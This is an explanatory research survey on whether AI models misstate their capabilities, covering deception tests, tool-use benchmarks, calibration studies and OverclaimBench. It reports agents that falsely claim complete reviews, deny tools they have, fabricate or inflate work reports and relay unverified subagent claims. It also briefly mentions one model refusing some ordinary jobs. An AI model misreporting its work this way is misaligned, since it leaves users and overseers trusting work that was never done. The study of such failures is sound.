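OpenAI labels a response "deceptive" when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, even if there is no evidence of a motive.

The improvement is large, but the tests closely resembled the training. During training, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying so. These included coding jobs with obstacles it could not overcome, tasks with broken tools, and requests with an important part missing, such as a question about an image that was not provided. A model could learn to recognise these situations without becoming more accurate about its abilities in general.

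A fourth test suggests that the lesson only partly carried over. AbstentionBench, which other researchers built, includes questions that nobody could properly answer as posed, perhaps because a detail is missing or the premise is false. GPT-5 declined to answer 53% of these questions, compared with 44% for o3.

More recent results are difficult to compare with these. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI also checked for deception in ordinary use. It took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply and used software to label the result. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to cause a very significant rise in misaligned behaviour, its term for conduct that departs from what the developer intends.

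OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used the same method in April and found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour were more common than in GPT-5.4 and others were less common. GPT-5.5 was flagged more often for fabricating facts, although OpenAI suspects that removing the identifying details produced some false alarms. In a separate check on coding work inside the company, GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though existing work was its own.

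These newer estimates concern real conversations, while the missing-chart test was designed to provoke failure, so a model could do worse on one and better on the other. The 87% for o3 and the 9% for GPT-5 also describe models released more than a year ago. But Lee's results from July 2026, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 97% in disputes at a venue, make it hard to argue that newer models have stopped claiming powers they lack.

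### Choosing a tool or admitting there isn't one

None of these tests can detect the opposite error, in which a model denies an ability it has. A model that answered every question with "I can't see any chart" would get a perfect score on OpenAI's missing-chart test but would be useless to anyone who had attached a chart. Measuring both errors requires a mix of requests that the model can and can't carry out.

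| | The model calls a tool | The model says it can't |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable tool is available | Correct | False denial of ability |
| No suitable tool is available | An attempt bound to fail, and often a false claim of ability | Correct |

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, run by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tests for both kinds of misreport. It gives a model a request and descriptions of some functions, or tools. In the "irrelevance" tests, none of the functions suits the request, and the model passes if it doesn't call any. In the "relevance" tests, at least one function is suitable, and the model passes if it makes a call, even if it gets the details wrong.

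A model can pass every irrelevance test by never calling a tool, or every relevance test by always calling one, so the two scores have to be read together. The user-contributed questions that the leaderboard's team added in 2024 included 875 irrelevance tests but only 41 relevance tests, so wrongly declining one more request lowers a model's relevance score on them by more than two percentage points.

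The irrelevance tests also miss false claims that a model makes without calling a function. For example, if a user asks for a table at a restaurant and the only function available checks the weather, a model that replies "I've booked your table" passes because it hasn't called a function.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) deals with this by scoring what the model does instead. The model can call a tool, ask for a missing detail, say that the available tools can't do the job, or answer directly. Saying the tools can't do the job when one of them could is a false denial. If the model answers directly when it needed a tool, it has skipped the step that would have supported its answer. Ross and colleagues found that leading tool-calling models of the time had significant room for improvement. Training that showed a model both preferred and rejected responses helped more than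 training on good examples alone.

Both tests are narrower than the situations that cause trouble in practice. They show the model a few tools with their descriptions, whereas a working agent may have dozens of tools and a long preceding conversation. Which response a model chooses is also only indirect evidence of how it would answer the question "Can you send email?"

### When "I can't" is false

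Outside these tests, researchers looking for false denials have to separate them from refusals, because "I can't" often means "I won't". This was true of many of the responses Li and colleagues studied.

One way to distinguish a denial of ability from a refusal worded as inability is to ask a model with a mail tool to send a threatening message and then a birthday greeting. If it answers "I can't send emails" to both, it is denying an ability it has. If it says this only about the threat, it is refusing, but the statement is still false, and a user who took it literally would conclude that the product can't send email.

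Agents that give up on solvable tasks are also easy to miss. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit when a task is impossible, which could make it more likely to call a hard task impossible. The tests in the system card wouldn't reveal this. In three of them, something essential was missing or broken, and the AbstentionBench score is the share of unanswerable questions the model declined, so needlessly refusing answerable questions doesn't lower it. The obvious control is to restore the missing charts and count how often the model still says it can't see them.

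Claims of impossibility, such as the Replit agent's statement that a deleted database was gone, are even harder to score. A tester can check "I have no tool for that" against the list of tools, but checking "nobody can restore this" requires knowing what the hosting company keeps, for how long, and whether someone there could recover the data by hand. A researcher could build such a test by deleting data from a system with a working rollback and asking the agent whether the data can be restored, then doing the same on a system without one. The second system is needed because an agent that always said yes would be right every time on the first.

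### Complaints on Reddit

User reports do include false denials. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft Research and the Georgia Institute of Technology, started with 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to find posts in which someone described an agent not behaving as they had expected, and sorted the failures into 23 categories. They found 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures.

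In 204 of these failures (3.1%), the agent misstated what tools it had. One user reported that an agent had said it couldn't email anyone, although it had a connector that let it use a Gmail account. The category includes both claims to tools the agent lacked and denials of tools it had, and the published total doesn't separate the two.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 write short scenarios based on the posts for a survey. In one, a user asks an assistant connected to their calendar to book a meeting. The assistant replies that it can view events but can't create them, although it had made bookings for the same user a week earlier. When the user reminds it of this, it repeats the denial, but a few messages later it creates the event.

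Some misstatements about ability were counted in a neighbouring category, which covers false statements about the files and services an agent works on and has 213 failures. In one scenario there, a coding assistant discusses a scientific paper as though it has read it. When the user asks it to check an equation, it says it can't see any PDF in the project, although the file is in the main folder. If that statement is sincere, the assistant had been claiming to have read a paper it couldn't find. Reports of work that never happened were more common than failures in either category, at 679.

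The 3.1% is a share of reported failures, not the chance that an agent will misstate its tools. Nobody knows how many tasks the same users gave their agents without incident. An agent that often failed in other ways could misstate its tools very often and still have a low share, because most of the complaints would be about its other failures.

The posts are also an unrepresentative sample. Most of the communities are for programmers, and 46% of the posts describing failures came from one community devoted to Claude. As with the incidents in the press, users don't report false denials that they believe. GPT-5.1, which sorted the posts, was also instructed to record no failure in ambiguous cases.

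Mittal and colleagues don't treat the Reddit counts as estimates of prevalence, and their survey shows why. In July and August 2026, they asked 73 people who regularly delegate work to agents whether they had experienced particular kinds of failure. The ranking of the 23 categories on Reddit had essentially no relation to their ranking in the survey (the correlation was 0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Flattery and excessive apology made up 1.3% of the Reddit failures, yet 13 of the 16 people asked about them had experienced them.

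Each participant judged only five categories, so between 14 and 17 people answered the question about misstated tools. At least about three in ten of them had experienced the problem, because it is not among the three failures that the researchers list as least experienced, and the most common of those three had happened to 5 of 17 people. Across all categories, participants had experienced the failure in 187 of 365 cases, or 51%.

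In a group this small, one more "yes" raises the share by six or seven percentage points. The participants were also unusually heavy users, and 45% of them worked in software engineering. A "yes" meant they had experienced the failure at least once, perhaps in hundreds of tasks, so even a precise figure would show how many people had experienced it, not how often it happens per request.

Participants considered assistants misstating which tools they had one of the least serious failures. It averaged 1.83 on a severity scale from 1 ("not at all serious") to 5 ("extremely serious"), compared with 4.24 for bypassing a security control. The low rating seems reasonable for the calendar assistant, which delayed its user by a few minutes and then booked the meeting. But the user in that scenario already knew that the assistant could make bookings. A first-time user would probably have believed the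 denial and booked the meeting by hand.

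## Can models predict which tasks they will succeed at?

The calendar assistant in Mittal and colleagues' survey said it couldn't create events, which was false. Most capabilities, though, are a matter of how often a model succeeds. An agent that fixes one software bug in three might still be able to predict which bugs it is likely to fix. Researchers test this by asking a model how likely it is to succeed at a task and comparing its answers with the results. Models nearly always overestimate their chances, but most do better than guesswork at predicting which tasks they will pass.

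### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual success rates. A model that gives itself a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks is well calibrated if it passes about 70 of them. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate the tasks a model passes from those it fails.

Suppose a model attempts N tasks. Let pᵢ be the probability it states for task i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it passes the task and 0 if it fails. The simplest measure of calibration is the mean stated probability minus the success rate:

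overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Errors can cancel out in this measure. A model that states 90% for the half of the tasks it fails and 10% for the half it passes has an overconfidence of zero. The Brier score avoids this by averaging the squared errors:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A model that always states 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of passed tasks that the model rated above it against the share of failed tasks that it rated above it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen passed task had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half:

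AUROC = P(p_pass > p_fail) + ½ P(p_pass = p_fail)

A score of 1 means the model rated every task it passed above every task it failed, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

A model can be badly overconfident and still discriminate well, as in this invented example.

| Task | Stated probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable throughout a project | 95% | Pass |
| Convert dates to another format | 90% | Fail |
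| Sort a customer list | 85% | Pass |
| Speed up a slow search | 80% | Fail |
| Fix an occasional crash | 70% | Fail |

The model's mean stated probability of success is 84% and its success rate is 40%, so it is overconfident by 44 percentage points. Its Brier score is 0.39, worse than if it had said 50% every time. But it rated the passed task higher in five of the six possible pairs of a passed and a failed task, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. In the sixth pair, it rated the date conversion, which it failed, above the customer list, which it passed.

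Anyone who knew about the 44 points could subtract them from each estimate, which would lower the Brier score to 0.20 and leave the ranking unchanged. But a model that stated 40% for all five tasks would have no overconfidence and an AUROC of 0.5, and its estimates wouldn't help anyone decide which tasks to give it.

A model can know its own abilities well and still have a low AUROC. If it has a 50% chance of passing each task in a set, a perfect forecaster would state 50% for every task and get an AUROC of 0.5, because chance decides which attempts succeed.

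### Forecasts before a coding task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) reported three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, later presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the first, they showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public test. For each task, they told the models not to solve it yet and asked how likely they were to solve it in a single attempt. They warned the models that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". Separately, they had each model attempt the tasks.

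The researchers switched off the models' reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved a task in its hidden reasoning and reported the result instead of predicting it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how reasoning models perform in normal use.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). Models with greater general ability were not consistently less overconfident or better at making this distinction, except in the Claude family. Overconfidence fell with each more capable Claude model, and discrimination appeared to improve. However, the Claude models had more room for improvement, since most of them discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

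The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether programmers would have done better. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (Cash et al., 2025) had compared people and models on easier tasks, asking both to estimate their performance before and after answering trivia questions and interpreting hand-drawn pictures. According to Barkan and colleagues, the models' estimates were typically at least as accurate as people's, and many models were more overconfident after answering than before. People are therefore overconfident too, although results on trivia may not apply well to programming.

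### When failure costs money

An estimate of success matters most when someone has to decide whether to attempt a task. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one Python task, which the model could accept or decline. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1.

They drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that none had. Half of the contracts were solvable, and the 512 series covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted or declined every contract would break even on average. A perfect forecaster would accept only the solvable half and make $4.50 per series. Leaving out borderline tasks should have made the decisions easier than they are in ordinary work.

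After each contract that a model accepted, it was told whether it had succeeded, and the whole history stayed in its context. The instructions also stated that accepting a contract and failing meant the model had been overconfident.

Only some models learned from experience. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more as they gained experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profits stayed near zero. No model became well calibrated, since even after repeated failures they all estimated their average chance of success at above the true 50%.

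The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones improved only slightly. In nearly all of its decisions, each model accepted a contract if the probability of success it stated was above a consistent threshold, and declined otherwise.

For someone who cares only about average profit, that threshold would be 50%. The models' thresholds were higher, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as aversion to risk. For example, a model with a threshold of 80% acts as though losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one.

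The thresholds may also be high because the models stated higher percentages than the estimates that guided their decisions. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's reported confidence may differ from its "true confidence", and they treat consistent decisions as evidence that the two match. But a model that added 30 points to every estimate would also follow a consistent threshold. The experiment shows that the reported numbers are closely related to what the models do, but it doesn't rule out that the models exaggerate them.

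### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models judge their chances of success better once they have looked at the problem. They used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in a real software project. They gave five OpenAI models and five Claude models up to 70 tool calls per task and asked for a new estimate after every call. This time they could include reasoning models with reasoning switched on, because the tasks were too long for a model to solve before giving its first estimate.

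All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Four models were significantly better at telling passes from failures after the work than at the first step. The Sonnet models improved at this initially because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to pass. Their confidence then rose on the tasks they were failing too, and they became worse at telling the two apart than they had been at the start. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

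*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studied a simpler version of the question and found that models could predict to a useful degree which factual questions they would answer correctly. It called a model's predicted probability of answering correctly P(IK), for "probability that I know". *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) extended the idea from knowing an answer to completing a task.

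The researchers used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder test in which the average solution changes 107 lines of code across about four files. For each task, one copy of a model did the work and another estimated the chance of success. For estimates made before the work, the second copy could read the project's code but not run it. For estimates made afterwards, it could examine the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). In one version, the researchers instructed it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

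The table shows overconfidence in percentage points, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Success rate | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 (0.62) | 39 (0.58) | 26 (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 (0.53) | 55 (0.51) | 40 (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 (0.64) | 34 (0.55) | 20 (0.64) |

After attempting the tasks, Gemini estimated a 77% success rate, but its actual rate was 22%. Its average estimate beforehand was 99%, which left almost no room to rate some tasks as more likely to succeed than others. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

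Before seeing the patch, all three models were slightly better at telling the tasks they would pass from the tasks they would fail than they were afterward. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the model from what made the task hard. The differences are too small to be sure of, because Gemini passed only 22 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

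Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. In one task, a one-line patch was supposed to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

That reviewer had found a real problem, but because so many patches failed, a reviewer who simply lowered every estimate would also look better calibrated. GPT improved in this way. It lowered its estimates by 12 points for failed patches and 11 for successful ones, and simple statistical rescaling of its original estimates would have corrected them better. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude by 16 and 8. The larger reductions for failed patches suggest that searching for bugs gave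 both models useful information, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Estimates made during the work fell, whereas Barkan and colleagues found that they rose. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, by which time it was underestimating its true success rate of 27%. The drop didn't help it identify failures, as its estimates fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed. Gemini did get better at distinguishing successes from failures, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 by halfway.

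The two studies used different models and tasks, and they questioned different agents. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh copy to inspect another agent's progress. Code may look wrong to a reviewer simply because it is unfinished. The estimates Kaddour and colleagues collected after the work are also closer to code review than to self-knowledge. They are still relevant to agents' reports, because an agent that writes "the fix is complete and correct" is making the same judgement about its patch.

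### What overconfidence costs

If success pays 1 and failure costs 1, an agent that succeeds with probability p gains on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

per attempt. At Gemini's estimate of 77%, that is a gain of 0.54. At its actual rate of 22%, it is a loss of 0.56. Someone who relied on the estimate and submitted all 100 patches would expect to finish 54 ahead and would finish 56 behind.

Making the model look for bugs wouldn't have prevented the loss, because it only lowered Gemini's average estimate to about 62%, which still implies a gain of 0.24 per patch. A user who knew how inflated the estimates were could break even by refusing every patch. To do better, they would need to find the 22 good patches. Accepting only those would gain 22. Gemini's estimates had an AUROC of 0.51, so they were almost no help in telling good patches from bad ones.

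More generally, if a success does a units of good and a failure does b units of harm, an attempt is worthwhile only if the probability of success, p, is greater than b/(a + b). If a failure does 49 times as much harm as a success does good, as could easily be true of a command run on live customer data, the threshold is 98%. Gemini's average estimate before starting work was above even that threshold.

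### Results from the second half of 2026

Newer models still overestimate how well they will do. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, had each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden tests. Every model's forecasts were too high on average, by 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 points for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) had three models try each task up to 32 times, to reduce the effect of luck on the results. The models had to type commands into a terminal, for example to configure a server. Before starting, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set of 100 tasks and by 15 on a harder set of 89. Two small models overestimated theirs by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All three lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than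 their success rates fell.

On a task involving a login system, GLM and Qwen each estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. The estimates may have reflected how manageable the task looked, which was the same for both models, rather than what either could do. Suvarna and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it may not be typical. In another case, Qwen gave itself only an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

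A good AUROC can also come from recognising that some tasks are harder than others. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separated this from predicting how a particular attempt will go. It tested an untrained agent, running on the small, older model Qwen2.5-7B, on chores in a simulated household. The agent's estimates in its opening steps scored about 0.83 when comparing different tasks. For attempts at the same task, its estimates before the first move scored 0.53 in one set of results and 0.40 in another. We would expect these scores if the agent could judge how hard a chore was but had no information yet about whether this attempt would go well.

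One recent model appears to underrate its own work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a preliminary study, had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch and then asked them how well they had done. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s when its true score was below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than ten points.

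However, Opus 5's actual average was 96.8%, so it had little room to overrate itself. When it did fail badly, its predictions were as wrong as the other models'. On one program, Opus 5 and Sol both predicted scores of around 70%, but Opus 5 scored 7% and Sol scored 14.5%.

Claude models also gave cautious estimates in *rTaste* (2026), in which research agents designed small experiments and forecast the results. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low, while GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities that were too high. Because the agents were forecasting experimental results rather than their own success at a task, this doesn't show that the newest Claude models underestimate their abilities. The agents' forecasts were also no more accurate than those of an outside model that read only their written plans. Experiments on introspection test whether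 models have inside knowledge that such a reader would lack.

The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much smaller when models answer test questions than when they do long tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by stated confidence. The error was 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.07 for the newer Claude Opus 4.6, and it fell from 0.20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also a recent model, did poorly, with an error of 0.34. Good calibration on test questions also doesn't guarantee good calibration on engineering tasks that take a day.

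### Training a model to judge its own ability

Showing a model how it did on similar tasks can improve its estimates. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested this with agents that operate simulated everyday apps, where a failed run often looks like a successful one. When agents just stated their confidence, they scored an average of 0.72 across four models for discrimination, which measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures. Estimates based on retrieved records of earlier tasks scored 0.86.

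Another way is to train the model itself. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small models, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, to decide whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system before attempting an answer. To determine the right choice, they first had each model try each problem five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was correct, while a multiple-choice science question required at least three correct attempts because guessing succeeds more often.

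The study compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example outputs. The examples contained either the correct choice alone or an explanation followed by the choice. The model itself or a larger one wrote the explanations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanation and choice, and is rewarded if the choice is correct.

The table shows results for one model, Qwen3-4B, in mathematics. Macro F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising problems the model can solve and problems it can't, so a model that always chooses to solve scores poorly. The last column compares the model's problem-solving performance with its performance before training.

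| Training | Macro F1 | Problem-solving ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on the choice alone | 0.41 | 13% |
| Fine-tuning with its own explanations | 0.65 | 95% |
| Fine-tuning with a larger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% |

Fine-tuning on the choice alone nearly destroyed this model's ability to do mathematics. The same weights produce both the self-assessment and the solution, so training that improves one can damage the other. Losing the ability to solve problems also makes the training examples out of date. Suppose a model can solve 70 out of 100 problems and learns to choose "solve" for exactly those 70. If the training leaves it able to solve only ten, at least 60 of its choices are now wrong, even though they all match the training examples.

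For this reason, Yang and colleagues retested each model's problem-solving after training and scored its choices against the new results. They note that Kadavath and colleagues, who had also trained models to predict their own success, did not compare the models' problem-solving before and after training.

Reinforcement learning gave the best self-assessment in nine of the twelve combinations of model and subject, tied in two and lost in one. It also preserved about 100% of problem-solving ability on average in both subjects. Part of the reason may be that its training penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. But when the researchers added such a penalty to fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B kept 97.5% of its ability and still scored only 0.66 on self-assessment, against 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same comparison. So preserving the model's ability doesn't explain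 the whole advantage.

A model could predict its own success fairly well just by learning which problems are hard for all models. To check for this, Yang and colleagues compared the trained models' choices on 722 programming problems with each model's own success rate and with that of an unrelated model, OLMoE. When they controlled for OLMoE's results, the choices still correlated with the model's own success rate, at between 0.22 and 0.32. When they controlled for the model's own results instead, the correlation with OLMoE's success rate was at most 0.09. So the models had learned something specific to themselves, though the correlations are modest. The result is more impressive because none of these models had trained on programming problems.

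We don't yet know whether this would work for the agents people use, because the trained models were small and the problems were short, with definite answers. A choice between "solve" and "delegate" also gives less information than a probability.

### Overconfidence and "this cannot be done"

Overconfidence makes a model more likely to claim falsely that it can do a task. Replit's agent was instead too pessimistic when it wrongly said that Lemkin's database could not be recovered. If that statement was a forecast of what the agent itself could do, it was an exception to the usual pattern of overconfidence.

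Models sometimes underestimate their chances of success, as Claude Opus 4.5 did late in its tasks. But estimating a 17% chance when the true figure is 27% is very different from predicting that success is impossible.

Overconfidence fits the Replit case better if the agent overrated its own answer. "Rollback doesn't cover databases" answers a factual question, and models are often overconfident in answers they have already produced. That could explain why the agent sounded so sure, but not why it said no, since an equally overconfident agent could have promised that the rollback would work. Outdated knowledge might explain why it gave that answer, and scoring rules that reward guessing might explain why it answered at all, but those explanations are separate from overconfidence.

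Overconfidence can also lead an agent to claim falsely that a task is impossible after failing at it. Suppose an agent tries and fails to restore data that had a 50% chance of being recoverable. If the agent can restore recoverable data 99% of the time, its failure leaves only a 1% chance that the data is recoverable. If its success rate is really only 22%, the chance is still 44%. An agent that overrates its skill will therefore be too quick to conclude from its own failure that the task is impossible. This may well happen in long debugging sessions, but it doesn't seem to fit the case of Replit's agent, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that it had tried the rollback.

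None of these experiments had a model estimate the probability that something could be done at all. The test suggested earlier, in which data is deleted from systems with and without a working rollback, could have the agent give a probability that the data is recoverable instead of a yes or no. If its average estimate fell below the true share of recoverable cases, the agent would be too pessimistic in a way that tests of coding confidence miss. An AUROC near 0.5 would be more worrying, because it would mean the agent's estimates were no better than chance at separating recoverable cases from unrecoverable ones.

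## Do models misreport even when the truth is in their own records?

A forecast can be wrong because the future is uncertain, but an agent reporting on finished work has usually already received the facts. An agent that opens 41 of 100 files and writes that it read the full source is contradicting its own record. OpenAI's o3 also contradicted its record when it described running code on a laptop that didn't exist.

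Ignorance is therefore a weak explanation for many false work reports, but not all. Early results can drop out of a long context. An agent may also give parts of a job to subagents, which are other agents that work in their own contexts and send back a summary. And a model can fail to use a fact that is in its context.

### Reviews of files that no agent opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with exactly what had reached their contexts. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five long but feasible jobs. In the three software jobs, the agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews an organisation's server configuration (100 files), and decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). In the two document jobs, it vets 240 mathematical proofs and turns a software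 team's backlog, spread over 519 documents, into a plan.

Each job ends with a one-page brief. The instructions also ask the agent to report how it scoped its review, which gives it an obvious place to mention anything it left out. The tools work, and the agent can access the files.

The researchers ran eight commercial models in their developers' own harnesses and four open-weight models (whose trained parameters are public) in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each of the five jobs 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three software jobs. Eleven models therefore had 100 runs each and Gemini had 40, for a total of 1,140.

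A file counted as touched if the agent or one of its subagents received at least one line that appeared in no other file, even if the file had several hundred lines. Seeing only the file's name did not count. A program checked this against the record, so no judgement was involved.

For each run in which the agent missed at least one file, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's brief and the lists of touched and untouched files. It then classified the run by whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it, or explicitly claimed to have read files in full when at least one of them was untouched.

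Agents touched every file in 366 runs and fell short in the other 774, which is 67.9% of the total. In those 774 incomplete runs, they claimed a complete review 409 times, left the gap unmentioned 213 times and admitted it 152 times. Smyth and colleagues call the first two outcomes misleading:

(409 + 213) / 774 = 622 / 774 = 80.4%

This figure is a share of incomplete runs; as a share of all 1,140 runs, it is 54.6%. Only the 409 explicit claims are false work reports in the strict sense, because an agent that doesn't mention unread files has written nothing that its record contradicts. They make up 52.8% of incomplete runs and 35.9% of all runs.

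| Model | Runs | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| All twelve models | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

Opus 5 and Sol made explicit false claims almost equally often. In the remaining incomplete runs, Opus 5 always disclosed the gap and Sol almost never did. Grok read less than either but seldom wrote anything false about it. Grok therefore ranks best of the twelve on false statements alone, but Opus 5 ranks best when omissions also count. GPT-5.6 Luna was worst on that broader measure, at 96%.

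Some of the false claims were far from the truth. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. It used no subagents that could have read the others, and one proof was too short to push anything out of its context. It may have requested every file in a single command and missed that the output was cut short, but that output would still have shown how little it had read.

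Others misled with true statements. In the release check, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and Terra had never opened 85 of the modules.

In one run of the release check, Opus 5 touched 175 of the 221 files and reported that it had read them all, "not a sample". In another, it touched 167 and explained that it had read about 100 in full and only searched the rest for particular faults. The researchers picked both runs as clear illustrations, so they don't show how often either kind of report occurs. They do show that the same model can report its work accurately in one run and inaccurately in another, even when the job is the same and the coverage is similar.

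### When subagents do the reading

Models differed greatly in how often they used subagents, so Smyth and colleagues repeated all five jobs with three Claude and three GPT models. An added instruction either required the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review or forbade it. Each condition had 600 runs.

Delegating to subagents made the reviews more thorough. The average share of files touched rose from 87% to 97%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the researchers conclude that subagents don't improve honesty.

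That conclusion is right about incomplete reviews, but someone deciding whether to use subagents would want to know about all the reviews. Without delegation, 276 of the 600 reports were misleading (46%), compared with 183 of 600 (31%) with delegation. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose total rose, from 45 to 48. The incomplete reviews in the two conditions also differed, because delegation had eliminated many of the gaps and those that remained may have been harder to notice.

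A model that delegates work may also misreport it out of ignorance. The researchers counted what the subagents had read, but the main agent may have seen only their summaries. If a subagent wrongly reported that it had finished its share, the main agent could repeat the claim with nothing in its own context to contradict it. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

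The runs without subagents are therefore better evidence. They contained 207 explicit claims of a complete review that the agent's own record contradicted, and summaries from other agents can't explain those claims.

### Missing the planted defects

A false claim of completeness matters most if the unread files contained something important. The researchers had planted 15 defects across the five jobs, such as a disabled alarm in a fraud-detection system and a backup process that reported success while failing. They checked which ones each brief identified.

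| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Left a gap unmentioned | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. These are rates per defect, although the paper's discussion at one point calls the result the chance of missing at least one defect.

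Unread files, not the false claim itself, explain most of the difference in missed defects. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of the admissions came in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. But their users knew that someone still had to look at the rest, while a user given a false assurance would have had no reason to check.

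Reading the relevant lines didn't always prevent misreporting, either. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign it off, in some runs it did. In those runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, as though that was what the file said. It also claimed to have checked every line and found every step justified, although the faulty step had no justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the one it had been given.

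### How far the figures carry

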